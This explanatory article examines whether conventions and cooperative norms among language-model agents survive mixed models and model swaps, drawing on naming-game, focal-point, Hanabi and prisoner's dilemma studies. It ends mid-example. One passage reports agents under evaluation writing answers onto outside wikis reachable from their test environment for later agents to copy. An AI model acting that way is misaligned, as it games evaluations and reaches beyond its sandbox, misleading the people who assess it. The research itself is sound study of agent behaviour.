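# Do norms among language-model agents survive mixed models and model replacement?

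## What a norm is among language-model agents, and what it means to change the model

A norm among language-model agents is a pattern of behaviour that the members of a group maintain by how they respond to one another. A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a large language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. It reads a situation, acts, reads the result and acts again. When many agents interact, they can settle on shared words for things, or on habits of helping each other, that nobody programmed.

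Most experiments on norms among language-model agents give every agent the same model and don't replace it, but commercial agents work under different conditions. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agent products and found that nearly all rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, each a family of related models from one developer. Agents from different products can therefore interact while running on different models, and each developer replaces its models on its own schedule. Whether a norm survives mixed models and model replacement depends on which part of the agent holds it.

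### The parts of an agent

A language-model agent is built around the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model continues a text. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, separates the weights from the fixed code and text around them, which it calls the scaffold or harness. The harness includes the system prompt (standing instructions placed at the start of every call to the model) and the code that runs the tools the model requests, such as opening a file or looking something up.

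Memory is a separate part of an agent. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, notes that a model keeps nothing between calls except what the caller puts back into its prompt. An agent's past is stored in files or a database outside the model, which the review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes as a persistent state that software can write, update and retrieve. *HEAMS* (2026), a framework for testing memory systems, distinguishes two ways of connecting memory to the model. Either the harness fetches relevant memories before each turn and stores the exchange afterwards, or the model decides when to consult memory and what to look up. If the model decides, a new model may not read the old records.

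Suppose five agents, A to E, each run a warehouse. When a shipment passes between two warehouses, both agents stamp it with a letter, Q or M, and the paperwork goes through only if the letters match. The group has settled on M. A line in agent C's memory says that on the last shipment to B, both sides stamped M and the records matched. An engineer can replace the model behind C and keep that line, so that the new model reads a record of the old model's choice. The engineer can also keep the model and delete the line, so that C handles the next shipment with the same weights but no sign that M is the custom.

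The two parts also last for different lengths of time. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, note that a memory store may build up over months or years, while teams replace the model much sooner for capability, cost, speed or availability, so the new model often inherits the old store. What the new model inherits depends on the store's format. A full transcript preserves every stamp. If a model condensed the transcript into notes, that model chose what to keep, and its notes on a month of shipments may contain only "use M" or omit the letter altogether.

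### Conventions and cooperative norms

The stamp is a convention, which is one of several equally good ways to coordinate and persists because others follow it. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises his 1969 analysis as treating a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the payoff to the agent on the left and the second is its partner's.

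| | Partner stamps Q | Partner stamps M |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent stamps Q** | 100, 100 | −50, −50 |
| **Agent stamps M** | −50, −50 | 100, 100 |

If an agent's partner stamps M with probability *p*, the agent earns 150*p* − 50 points on average by stamping M and 100 − 150*p* by stamping Q. These averages depend only on how likely the partner is to stamp the same letter, so M is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half.

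A cooperative norm is a shared practice of cooperating in situations where each agent could gain by defecting. Suppose the warehouse agents can also lend each other truck space. The lender loses 1 and the borrower gains 3. When two agents meet, they decide simultaneously whether to lend.

| | Partner lends | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent lends** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Agent refuses** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

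An agent gets 1 more by refusing than by lending, whatever its partner does, but if both refuse, each gets 0 instead of the 2 they would get if both lent. This is a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this form at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the name and the story about prison sentences.

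The payoffs give an agent no reason to lend in a single meeting, but repeated meetings can. The economist Robert Sugden argued that "tit-for-tat", cooperating for as long as the other side does, could establish itself as a convention of reciprocity. Against a partner that plays this way, an agent that always refuses gets 3 points in the first meeting and none after that. Over ten meetings it earns 3 points, compared with 20 if both had lent every time. The norm then includes refusing a partner that has refused, as well as lending.

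Theories of human norms usually include more about people's mental states. Lewis required common knowledge, meaning that everyone conforms, everyone knows that everyone conforms, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms* (Bicchieri and Sontuoso, 2020) treats social norms as regularities in games with mixed motives, like the lending game. People follow such a norm provided they believe that enough others will follow it and that enough others think they ought to. It is hard to establish whether a language model has beliefs of this kind.

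*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) therefore defines a norm by behaviour alone, using three conditions. First, a community must show a regularity. Second, the community must maintain it socially, which requires that agents can affect one another, act as if something is at stake for them, and can raise or lower one another's stakes. Third, other communities in similar conditions must be able to arrive at a different regularity. The stamp qualifies because both sides lose points for a mismatch and another five agents might have settled on Q. The definition deliberately leaves out why an agent conforms, so it can be applied to any model, but the reason for conforming is also what is most likely to change when the weights do.

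### Why mixing models may break the two kinds differently

Self-play is play between copies of one model, and cross-play is play between different models. If agents A, B and C run on one model and D and E run on another, the group is a mixed population. Four of its ten possible pairs are self-play and six are cross-play, so most random meetings are between different models.

Suppose E's model leads it to stamp Q while the other four agents stamp M. E loses 50 points at every meeting. Each of the others meets E a quarter of the time and averages 62.5 points per meeting. The mismatch lowers everyone's score, but it lowers E's most, and E would gain by switching to M.

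If E always refuses to lend and the other four always lend, E earns 3 per meeting and the others average 1.25. E does best by breaking the practice, so an agent that copied whatever earned most would stop lending too. This exploitation continues unless the lenders refuse E in return, which requires them to recognise E and have a record of what it did.

Actual models do not always choose the option with the highest payoff. A model may lend because its training favours helpfulness, or stay with Q through a long run of losses. Still, the payoffs encourage agreement in the stamping game and discourage cooperation in a lending game without reciprocity.

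### The naming game

Researchers study conventions among agents mainly with the naming game. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran it with groups of 24 agents and, in the standard version, ten letters to choose from. At each step the program draws two agents at random and each picks a letter. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent's prompt lists its last five interactions, with its own choice, the partner's choice, whether they matched and the points so far. The prompt also instructs the agent to maximise its own points given how the other player behaves. The program shuffles the list of letters every time so that position doesn't favour any letter.

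The prompt never mentions a group. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), which uses a two-word version, also stresses that agents have an incentive to match their current partner but none to bring about agreement across the population. If all the agents settle on one letter, that is a by-product of many separate attempts to match.

For a version with only the letters Q and M, Ashery and colleagues measured how often Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct picks each letter after a given history. We can use those frequencies to follow the five warehouse agents from the start, when they have no history.

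1. A meets B. With no history the model picks M 50.8% of the time, close to a coin toss. Say A stamps Q and B stamps M. Both lose 50.
2. C meets D. Both happen to stamp M, and both gain 100.
3. A meets C. After playing Q and seeing M, the model switches to M 95.1% of the time. After a match on M it repeats M 99.0% of the time. The two therefore match on M with a probability of about 94%, and we can suppose they do.
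4. B meets D. B played M and saw Q, so it now stamps Q (99.5%), while D stays with M. They miss each other.

A and C will now pick M almost every time. B, after two mismatches, picks M at its next meeting with a probability of 84.8%. D, which has just lost points with M, switches to Q with a probability of 84.1%, and E has not played yet. M is ahead, but the group has not settled on it. These probabilities reflect the model's rule of thumb, which is to repeat what worked and to copy the partner after a failure. Populations of language-model agents can reach agreement in this game, but every population that Ashery and colleagues ran used a single model, so all the agreement came from self-play.

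*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) starts from an older form of the game, which has no points. Each agent holds a list of words, and a speaker utters one word from its list. If the listener already has the word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it to its list. An agent's memory is this list rather than a record of recent rounds, so a change of model would act on a different kind of memory.

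### Five kinds of change

"Changing the model" can describe several different events, and they remove different things from the group.

| Change | Models | Memory | In the warehouse group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed models from the start | Two or more | Empty for all | A, B and C start on one model, D and E on another, with no custom yet |
| Model swap | One agent's model changes | Kept | C gets a new model and still has its record of Ms |
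| Newcomer without memory | Same model or another | Empty for one agent | A new agent takes over C's warehouse; the other four still have their records |
| Everyone's memory wiped | Unchanged | Empty for all | All five keep their models and lose every record of M |
| Provider's update | Many agents change at once | Kept | A, B and C change overnight; D and E do not |

Mixing models from the start tests whether a norm can form, but does not by itself show whether an existing norm would last. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise set-up for swapping models. The harness stays fixed, only the model changes, and the new model continues from the state and history the old one left. The paper contrasts this inherited history with the history the new model would have built up had it done the earlier work itself.

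A newcomer has no such record and has to learn from its partners, which can be quick for a convention. If the newcomer runs on the Llama model above and the other four always stamp M, the measured odds imply that it stamps M at its second meeting about 97% of the time, whichever letter it tried first. Wiping every agent's memory leaves no partner who remembers the convention. If M then returns in one restart after another, it probably comes from a bias toward M in the model's weights.

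A provider's update changes several agents' models at once, which affects how often each agent meets a partner still on the old model. When only C changes, every partner it meets still runs on the old model, but when A, B and C change together, each of them meets an unchanged partner in only half its meetings. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes aliases for Gemini models that switch automatically to the newest stable version, so an agent's model can change without any action by its operator. Anthropic treats an undated name such as claude-sonnet-4-6 as a fixed snapshot. Fixed versions are eventually retired too, and under Anthropic's *Model deprecations* policy, requests to a retired model fail, so everyone still using it has to switch to another model.

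### What "the norm survived" has to mean

Suppose that a provider updates the model behind all five warehouse agents and that afterwards they stamp M on 90% of shipments. Interpreting that figure requires two comparisons. The first is with an unchanged group that starts from the same history and keeps the old model. If that group also falls to 90%, the update did not weaken the norm. The second is with fresh agents on the new model that never had the norm. If they also stamp M 90% of the time, the new model favours M, and the old convention may have contributed nothing. There is reason to think the norm carried over only if fresh agents behave clearly differently, for example by stamping M half the time. This second comparison needs many fresh groups, because any single group may settle on M by chance.

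Choi and colleagues combine two baselines of this kind into one number. Let *v*(X) be the average of some behaviour when the old model works throughout, *v*(Y) the average when the new model works throughout, and *v*(X→Y) the average when the new model takes over the old one's history. The shift is

(*v*(X→Y) − *v*(Y)) / (*v*(X) − *v*(Y)).

Zero means that the new model behaves as it would have anyway, and one means that it behaves like its predecessor. If the rate is 96% for the unchanged group, 50% for the fresh groups and 90% after the update, the fraction is 40/46, or 0.87. The fraction means little when the two baselines are nearly equal, so Choi and colleagues leave such cases out. Their baseline for the new model has its own history, and Goyal and Ray similarly compare a model reading inherited memory with the same model reading memory it wrote. This avoids blaming the new model's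 weaknesses on what it inherited. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, made matched comparisons another way, by saving pairs of agents once their practice had formed and resuming the same saved history under each condition, including no change and a full wipe.

The measurement has to count the stamps on the shipments rather than the agents' remarks about stamping, because Anagnou and Salge warn that an agent may apologise for a breach and promise to do better without changing what it does. It also has to run long enough for an updated agent to lose its inherited record. With a memory of five interactions, this happens after five meetings. In a group of five, where each random pairing involves two agents, that takes 12 or 13 pairings on average. If M is still in use after that, either the agents are sustaining it through their current dealings with each other or the new model is biased towards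 M. The fresh groups are included to distinguish between these explanations.

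## Is it a norm, or a habit that all copies of one model share?

Copies of one model can agree without coordinating. When Ashery and colleagues let agents choose from the whole alphabet, populations consistently converged on the letter A, because individual agents overwhelmingly picked A before any interaction. If the model behind the warehouse agents had such a preference for M, all five would stamp M on their first shipment. The group would seem to have a norm, but the agreement would come only from the model's weights, and a new model with other preferences could end it.

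Experimenters try to rule out a shared habit in advance. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) uses invented labels, so that no label is the correct answer. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) includes a check of which letters agents pick in the first round. Both precautions concern what a model picks when it has no history. A model can also have habits in how it reacts to a history, and these are harder to see.

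### The data-leakage objection

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections to the naming-game experiments. The simpler objection is that once two agents match on a word, the simulation code removes the other words from their lists, so it is trivial that they pick the same word again.

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defends the rule as a standard part of the naming game and points out that it cannot explain agreement across a group. If one pair has matched on Q and another on M, the rule keeps each pair on its own word. A later study from the same research group provides a better answer, because its agents still nearly always reach consensus when they carry only a record of their last five interactions and both words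 are always available.

The more serious objection is data leakage, meaning that a model has already seen in training what an experiment is supposed to discover. It runs in four steps:

1. Models learn from text that includes decades of research on coordination games.
2. A model can recognise from the prompt that it is in such a game.
3. A model that recognises the game knows that players should repeat a successful choice and that play converges.
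4. Agents acting on this knowledge would produce the same data as agents working out a convention for themselves.

If all four hold, convergence in the naming game is no evidence that conventions arise spontaneously.

Nobody disputes that the research is in the training text, and there is good evidence that models recognise it. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what theory the set-up resembled, what to do after a success and how the game would converge. Most models identified a coordination game and the best move, and many also predicted convergence. Newer models seem to recognise experiments more often. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of social simulations updated in September 2026, gave six recent models the instructions from 576 studies, and the models identified the study's purpose in 65.2% of cases. Earlier models identified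 it in 50.8% of cases in a pilot, though on a different and much smaller set of papers.

It is less clear that a model that recognises the game also knows how a population playing it behaves. Flint Ashery and colleagues noticed that the models had taken "globally" to mean "between the two players". When they asked directly whether the opponent was one player or a whole population, every model they tested answered one player, every time. The models described a strategy of sticking with the first successful word, which is sensible with a single partner but would leave different pairs in a group of 24 stuck on different words. The groups converged, so the models cannot have been following that strategy.

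The reply concedes that the rule of repeating what worked may come from training. This does little to weaken its case, because an agent can learn the rule from a textbook while the group's choice between Q and M still depends on which agents met each other. Barrie and Törnberg themselves cite evidence that economics students reach equilibrium in coordination games more often than other people, but that gives little reason to deny that economists have conventions.

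The remaining claim is that the two explanations predict the same data. Flint Ashery and colleagues offer two observations against it. Small groups of committed agents can overturn an established word, and populations on Llama 3.1 sometimes abandon one with no outside push, always in favour of the word that agents on that model settle on more easily. Agents reciting the textbook strategy would have kept the established word. Both observations are good evidence against a memorised script, but the second is hard to use as evidence for a norm, because the model's weights are what lead the population to drop the word everyone has been using.

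So the reply can rebut the objection about data leakage without resolving the worry about shared habits. Barrie and Törnberg's own remedy, a new game that is absent from every model's training data, has the same limitation. It would stop agents from drawing on memorised research about the game, but they would all still share one set of weights.

### How group size turns a slight lean into a certainty

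A model can be neutral at its first choice and still favour one label later. In the warehouse example, Llama 3.1, acting as agent B, picks M 84.8% of the time after its two mismatches. If the model treated the letters alike, swapping them throughout B's history would make it pick Q 84.8% of the time, but Ashery and colleagues measured 45.1%. Checking first choices cannot detect this bias, and it may still occur with newly invented labels.

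Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured what such leanings do in groups of different sizes. Running a language model for every choice of ten thousand agents would be very expensive, so they extracted each model's choice probabilities once and reused them. With two words, a single interaction has four possible records (the agent's own word and its partner's), and a memory of up to five interactions has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible states. For each state they wrote the history into the prompt and fixed the format of the answer, so that the chosen word would come at a known position. They then read off the scores *w*₁ and *w*₂ that the model gave the two words there, and converted them into a probability:

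P(word 1) = exp(*w*₁/*T*) / (exp(*w*₁/*T*) + exp(*w*₂/*T*)).

*T* is the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, and was fixed at 0.5. A simulated agent looks up its current memory in the resulting table and draws a word according to the probabilities listed there.

This shortcut seems to be accurate. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in a preprint of the same title, compared the table for Microsoft's Phi-4 with 1,000 written answers for each of 64 memory states. The two methods differed at the 5% significance level in four states, and chance alone would produce about three such differences. In each of the four, the methods agreed on which way the model leaned.

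The 2026 study covers four models and eleven pairs of words, such as "short" and "tall", and all agents in a population used the same model. Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes created one where they had none, and sometimes reversed it. For instance, a single Llama 3.1 agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favour "gay".

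Larger groups were also more predictable. GPT-4o agents start out neutral between "White" and "African". Among runs that reached consensus, groups of three settled on "African" in 59.9%, groups of ten in 72.0%, groups of 100 in 98.1% and groups of 1,000 in effectively all. One or two lucky matches fill everyone's memory in a group of three and decide the outcome, but no early streak reaches everyone in a group of 1,000, where the model's slight lean affects every meeting.

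Above some threshold size, every population that agrees at all settles on the same word. The threshold is two agents for Llama 3.1 choosing between "short" and "tall", and about ten thousand for Qwen QwQ-32B choosing between "Black" and "White". A few combinations of model and word pair are exceptions, because large Llama populations often fail to agree when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

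For very large groups Flint and colleagues used an equation instead of a simulation. Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents with memory state *k*, and let *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the probability that an agent in state *i* ends up in state *k* after meeting an agent in state *j*. Then

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

The first term counts agents leaving state *k* and the sum counts agents arriving. Full agreement on either word is normally a steady state of the equation. A few stray uses of the other word may then either die out or spread, and in many cases they die out whichever word the group has agreed on. In those cases, a large group that began in agreement on the less favoured word would keep it, although no large group starting with empty memories ever reaches that agreement.

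### Norm or scaffolding

Anagnou and Salge call the regularities in these large populations scaffolding, and they distinguish two kinds that fall short of their behavioural definition of a norm. In environmental scaffolding, the surroundings fix the behaviour and no member reacts to whether another conforms. Animals in a dry landscape, for example, may all drink at the same water source because it is the only one. In social scaffolding, the members do react to one another, but the structure of their interaction allows only one outcome. Their example is high-frequency trading, where each firm must match its rivals' speed and every market of the same design ends in a race towards the technical limit.

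They propose testing whether behaviour becomes more uniform across the group, whether the regularity disappears when members can no longer affect what is at stake for each other, and whether repeated runs under similar conditions settle on different outcomes.

The naming game with ten letters passes the first test easily. Anagnou and Salge also credit it with social maintenance because each agent's score depends on its partner's choice, although nobody had tested this by removing that dependence. Different runs end on different letters, so the game passes the third test, but only weakly because some letters win far more often than others. Above the threshold that Flint and colleagues found, it fails the third test and the agreement is social scaffolding. By these criteria, ten GPT-4o agents that agree on "African" have a norm but a thousand do not, even though each agent chooses with the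 same probabilities in both groups.

This verdict is reasonable for groups that start with empty memories, but less useful for groups that change models. Anagnou and Salge explicitly exclude an alternative that would be stable if a group were placed in it but that no group reaches from similar starting conditions. A model swap can place a group in such a state, because the new model inherits an agreement it might never have produced. For groups that change models, we therefore also need to know whether the new model would keep using the inherited word.

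### Changing the payoffs

Another way to tell a response to the situation from a habit is to change the game's payoffs. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this with twelve open-weight models. In his altered version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns more than defecting in every round, whatever the partner does. People playing the ordinary game tend to defect more in the last round, when their partner can no longer retaliate. An agent gains nothing by defecting in the last round of the altered game, but Qwen3-32B, which cooperated throughout the first nine rounds, still defected in 32% of final rounds. Three of the ten models with usable data showed some last-round defection of this kind.

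A bargaining game gave similar results. One agent proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. Refusing normally leaves both with nothing, but in the altered version the responder gets 40 points for refusing, so it should refuse anything less. Only one model, a small one trained to reason at length, set its threshold at 40. Qwen3-32B set its threshold at about 30, close to where people usually start refusing in the ordinary game, and accepted offers of 33 and 37 when refusing would have earned it more points. Another model accepted every offer, even 10. When Bin Tareaf asked the models whether they recognised the games, their answers did not predict any of this behaviour, so whether a model can name a game is a poor guide to whether it is replaying it.

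Of his results, those from the naming game look most like a shared habit. Six models reached agreement after 50 interactions, the earliest his rule could detect it. In the five models whose records he kept, both agents chose the first name in the list in every one of the first twenty meetings. When he gave each agent the names in its own random order, the five models still converged on the same name as before, but took 75 to 129 interactions. They evidently shared a preference for that name, and the common order had let them act on it immediately. The delay suggests that the agents did adjust to each other somewhat once they no longer saw the same order.

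Bin Tareaf also rewarded agents for choosing different names, and reports that this did not reverse the formation of conventions. On the natural reading, agents kept agreeing even when agreement lost them points. If so, the payoffs cannot be maintaining the agreement, and at least part of it would fail Anagnou and Salge's second test. All twelve models are small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so current frontier models may respond to altered payoffs much better.

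### What a change of model can reveal

Changing the model while keeping the payoffs fixed is another way to test the same question. Suppose the warehouse group reliably stamps M. The two simplest explanations for this predict different results when the model changes.

| What keeps the group on M | Same model, every memory wiped | New model, memories kept |
|---|---|---|
| The model's preference for M | M returns | M lasts only if the new model also favours it |
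| The records in memory | M or Q, by chance | M lasts if the new model follows the records |

Other agents' expectations can also sustain a convention. If only C changes models, it would have a reason to return to M even if it ignored its own records, because its four partners still stamp M. If all five change together, only the inherited records can carry the convention over.

Most real regularities will be a mixture, and one unplanned case shows how to measure the proportions. In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating discovered that a few small wikis accepted edits from inside their test environment, and began leaving each other answers. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed the edits. Each agent ran for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, so conventions could pass between them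 only through the pages. For 17 choices between two forms, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth question of a test, they fitted

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ,

where ρ is the share of form A already on the page. The number μ_A is the probability that an agent writes A when the page shows only B, and μ_B is the reverse. Their sum measures the pull of the agents' own habits, and the rest is copying. It averaged 0.09 for names coined on the wiki, 0.23 for near-synonyms and 0.28 for typographic habits such as capital letters. What the agents actually read was not logged, so the formula shows what predicts their writing and does not prove that they copied it.

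Judging by these numbers, a group's coined names should outlast its typographic habits, such as capitalization, when the model changes. Form A's share comes to rest where P(A) = ρ, at μ_A/(μ_A + μ_B), which depends only on the agents' habits. If a new model copies as readily as the old one but has a different resting share, and each generation of agents sees only what the last one wrote, the distance to the new resting share shrinks by 9% per generation for a coined name and by 28% for a typographic habit. After ten generations, 39% of the distance would remain for the coined name and 4% for the typographic habit.

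A model's readiness to copy what it reads also depends on its weights, so no convention is stored in memory alone. If a new model ignored the text in memory, both kinds of convention would end at once.

Results are hardest to interpret when the old and new models lean the same way. Flint and colleagues found that, given the pair "her" and "his", populations on Qwen QwQ-32B and on Phi-4 converge on "her", while those on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 converge on "his", even though single agents on all four models start out nearly alike. Suppose a Qwen group uses "her", an engineer moves every agent to Phi with its memory intact, and the group carries on using "her". This could be due to a convention stored in memory or to a bias that both models share. Choi and colleagues' measure of inherited behaviour doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the two models' baselines are nearly equal.

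An experimenter could distinguish a norm from a shared bias by starting the group on the word that neither model favours. Ashery and colleagues started groups in agreement in their experiments on committed minorities by filling every agent's memory with a single word. An experimenter could fill the Qwen agents' memories with "his" and then switch the agents to Phi. If "his" lasts well beyond the five interactions that each memory holds, the shared bias cannot be the reason, because it favours "her". If the group then switches to "her" after its memories are wiped, the agents' records of each other's choices had kept "his" in use.

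Calculations in the preprint suggest that "his" would last. In very large groups, stray uses of "her" die out under either model, about five times faster under Phi than under Qwen. The calculations also suggest that agents with identical memories could keep or lose an agreement depending on which model replaces theirs. GPT-4o agents who have agreed on "White" rather than "Black" should keep the word after a move to Phi, but after a move to Llama 3.1, stray uses of "Black" should spread until the agreement breaks down. These predictions apply to groups in which every agent changes at once, and they are untested because Flint and colleagues gave each population one model throughout.

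## How agents on different models play with one another

Two agents on different models may prefer different words, react differently to a mismatch, or differ in whether they cooperate. Researchers study these differences by comparing cross-play, which pairs different models, with self-play, which pairs a model with itself. Mixed pairs often coordinate, but how much they cooperate depends heavily on the less cooperative partner.

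### What stands out to a language model

Two agents that have never met have no shared history to guide them, so they reliably choose the same option only if it stands out to both. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point. For example, two people who must name the same number between 1 and 100 without talking often succeed by picking 1, 50 or 100.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The options in one question were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. They told each model that its partner was another language model, without naming it, and that both would earn points only if they chose the same option. They ran each question 90 times, with the options in three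 different orders.

They measured agreement with the index

*m* × Σⱼ *n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)),

where *m* is the number of options, *n* is the number of answers and *n*ⱼ is the number of answers that chose option *j*. The part after *m* is the probability that two answers drawn at random agree. Multiplying by *m* gives random choice a score of about 1, and with five options full agreement scores 5.

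On the Nottingham questions, three large Llama models together averaged 2.50 and two large Qwen models 2.14, compared with 2.18 for people. On the Amsterdam questions, the Llama models averaged 2.24, the Qwen models 1.92 and people 1.85. Models from one family therefore agree with each other about as often as people do, but often on different answers from the ones people choose. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida, while models tended to choose whichever came first in the list. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people trying to guess a partner's choice favoured 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

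Some models wrote that they picked the first option because another language model would probably do the same. The first option is a good focal point if both agents see the list in the same order. If each sees its own shuffled list of five and takes the first item, they match only one time in five. Extra reasoning did not solve the problem. With reasoning set to high, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long analysis and still chose the first item of a shuffled list.

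Agreement was substantially higher within a single model family than in a pool of Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models. Aharon and colleagues do not report how often particular pairs of families matched, but they did mix one model with people. Adding GPT-oss-120B's answers to the human ones lowered the index by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. When the prompt placed the model and its partner in the same city as the human participants, the index fell by only 0.09 and 0.49. So a model can look for someone else's focal points if the prompt describes its partner, but an agent meeting a stranger usually cannot count on having that description.

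### Why copies match, and when that hurts them

Part of the advantage of a shared model is arithmetic. Suppose one model picks option *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, another picks it with probability *q*ᵢ, and the two choose independently. The probability that they match is

Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ = ½(Σ *p*ᵢ² + Σ *q*ᵢ²) − ½ Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)².

The first term on the right is the average of the two models' match rates in self-play, and the term subtracted from it is never negative. So in a first meeting, a mixed pair cannot match more often than the two models do, on average, with their own copies.

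Suppose warehouse agents stamp either M or Q. Agents on model X stamp M 90% of the time, and agents on model Y stamp M 60% of the time. Two X agents match in 82% of first meetings, two Y agents in 52%, and a mixed pair in 58%. If Y agents instead stamp Q 90% of the time, they also match each other in 82% of first meetings, but they match X agents in only 18%. High agreement in self-play is therefore weak evidence that a model's agents will agree with agents on other models.

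*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well copies of the same model do together when they have no history of play. Each of 13 models played single-round games against copies of itself, and each agent was told that its partner was running the same model. The paper compared the results with the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own. A score of 0 means the pair earned as much as in the game's worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 is the best joint result and −1 is the worst. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1.00 in five of the seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four. The smaller open-weight models did less well overall, though some came close in games that reward matching.

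Several of the small models did very badly in games that reward players for choosing differently. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result. Suppose two warehouse agents must each send a truck to dock 1 or dock 2, and the trucks block each other if they arrive at the same dock. If both agents run on the same model, see the same prompt and choose dock 1 with probability *p*, they avoid each other with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is at most one half, and much lower if the model strongly prefers one dock. Gemini and GPT-5.6 did well in these games too, probably by using a difference between the two prompts, such as which agent was called Player 1.

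Mixed pairs should have an advantage here. If one model chooses dock 1 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, they avoid each other in 82% of meetings. The same preferences hurt mixed pairs in the stamping game. Sinishaw and colleagues tested only self-play, so this advantage is still a prediction. If it holds, an operator who wants agents to divide up work may benefit from mixing models.

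Sharing a model also helped less when more agents played. In a coordination game between two teams of two or three agents, with two options each, eight of the eleven open-weight models scored below the equilibrium baseline, even though every agent ran on the same model. The two strongest models were left out of the team games because of the cost.

### Mixed teams in Hanabi

Agents can't adapt to each other when they make only a single choice, but the card game Hanabi requires a long series of choices. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and use a limited supply of clues to tell each other the colour or number of their cards. The team scores up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. Players need to work out why a teammate gave a particular clue, so shared conventions about clues help a great deal.

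In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) found that teams of only Grok 3 Mini agents averaged 14.9 points and teams of only o4-mini agents averaged 11.3. Teams of two to five players with exactly one Grok agent scored between these averages. Even when the Grok agent took only a fifth of the turns, it raised the score by about 1.7 points.

Older Hanabi agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error over very many games, scored about 24 points in two-player self-play but lost much of their advantage with unfamiliar partners. An agent that has only practised with copies of itself can develop a private code that other players don't understand. For instance, a clue about red cards might mean "discard your oldest card". Language models learn about Hanabi mostly from text written by people, and developers all use much of the same text. This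 could explain why language models play together more easily, but Ramesh and colleagues did not test it.

Their result is also weaker evidence of shared conventions than it may seem, because a Hanabi score depends on individual skill. Replacing a weak player with a strong one can raise the score even if the team communicates less well than before. A cleaner test would mix two models that score equally in self-play, so that any drop in the mixed team's score would show that the models misunderstand each other. Ramesh and colleagues tested only one pair of models and describe their evidence as preliminary.

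### How one defector changes a pair

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent that adjusts to a defector starts defecting too. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports almost exactly this behavior.

The experiment used four open-weight models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights. Each model played in seat A against each of the other three in seat B, giving twelve ordered pairings. Every pairing played four games in three modes: answering directly, reasoning step by step first, or reasoning privately first. Each of the resulting 144 combinations ran ten times, with 50 rounds per run. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator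 gets 0.

When the models answered directly, the three larger ones cooperated in every round with their own copies, and they did the same with each other. Llama and Qwen come from different companies, so neither a shared model nor a shared family was necessary for full cooperation. Llama-3-8B, on the other hand, defected in almost every round against its own copy, and all six pairings that included it collapsed into mutual defection. Take the pairing with Llama-3-70B:

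1. In the first round there is no history. The 70B model cooperates and the 8B model defects, so they get 0 and 5 points.
2. The 70B model's next prompt lists that defection. The prompt also instructs it to maximise its own total and to consider how its opponent has played. Within two or three rounds it begins to defect.
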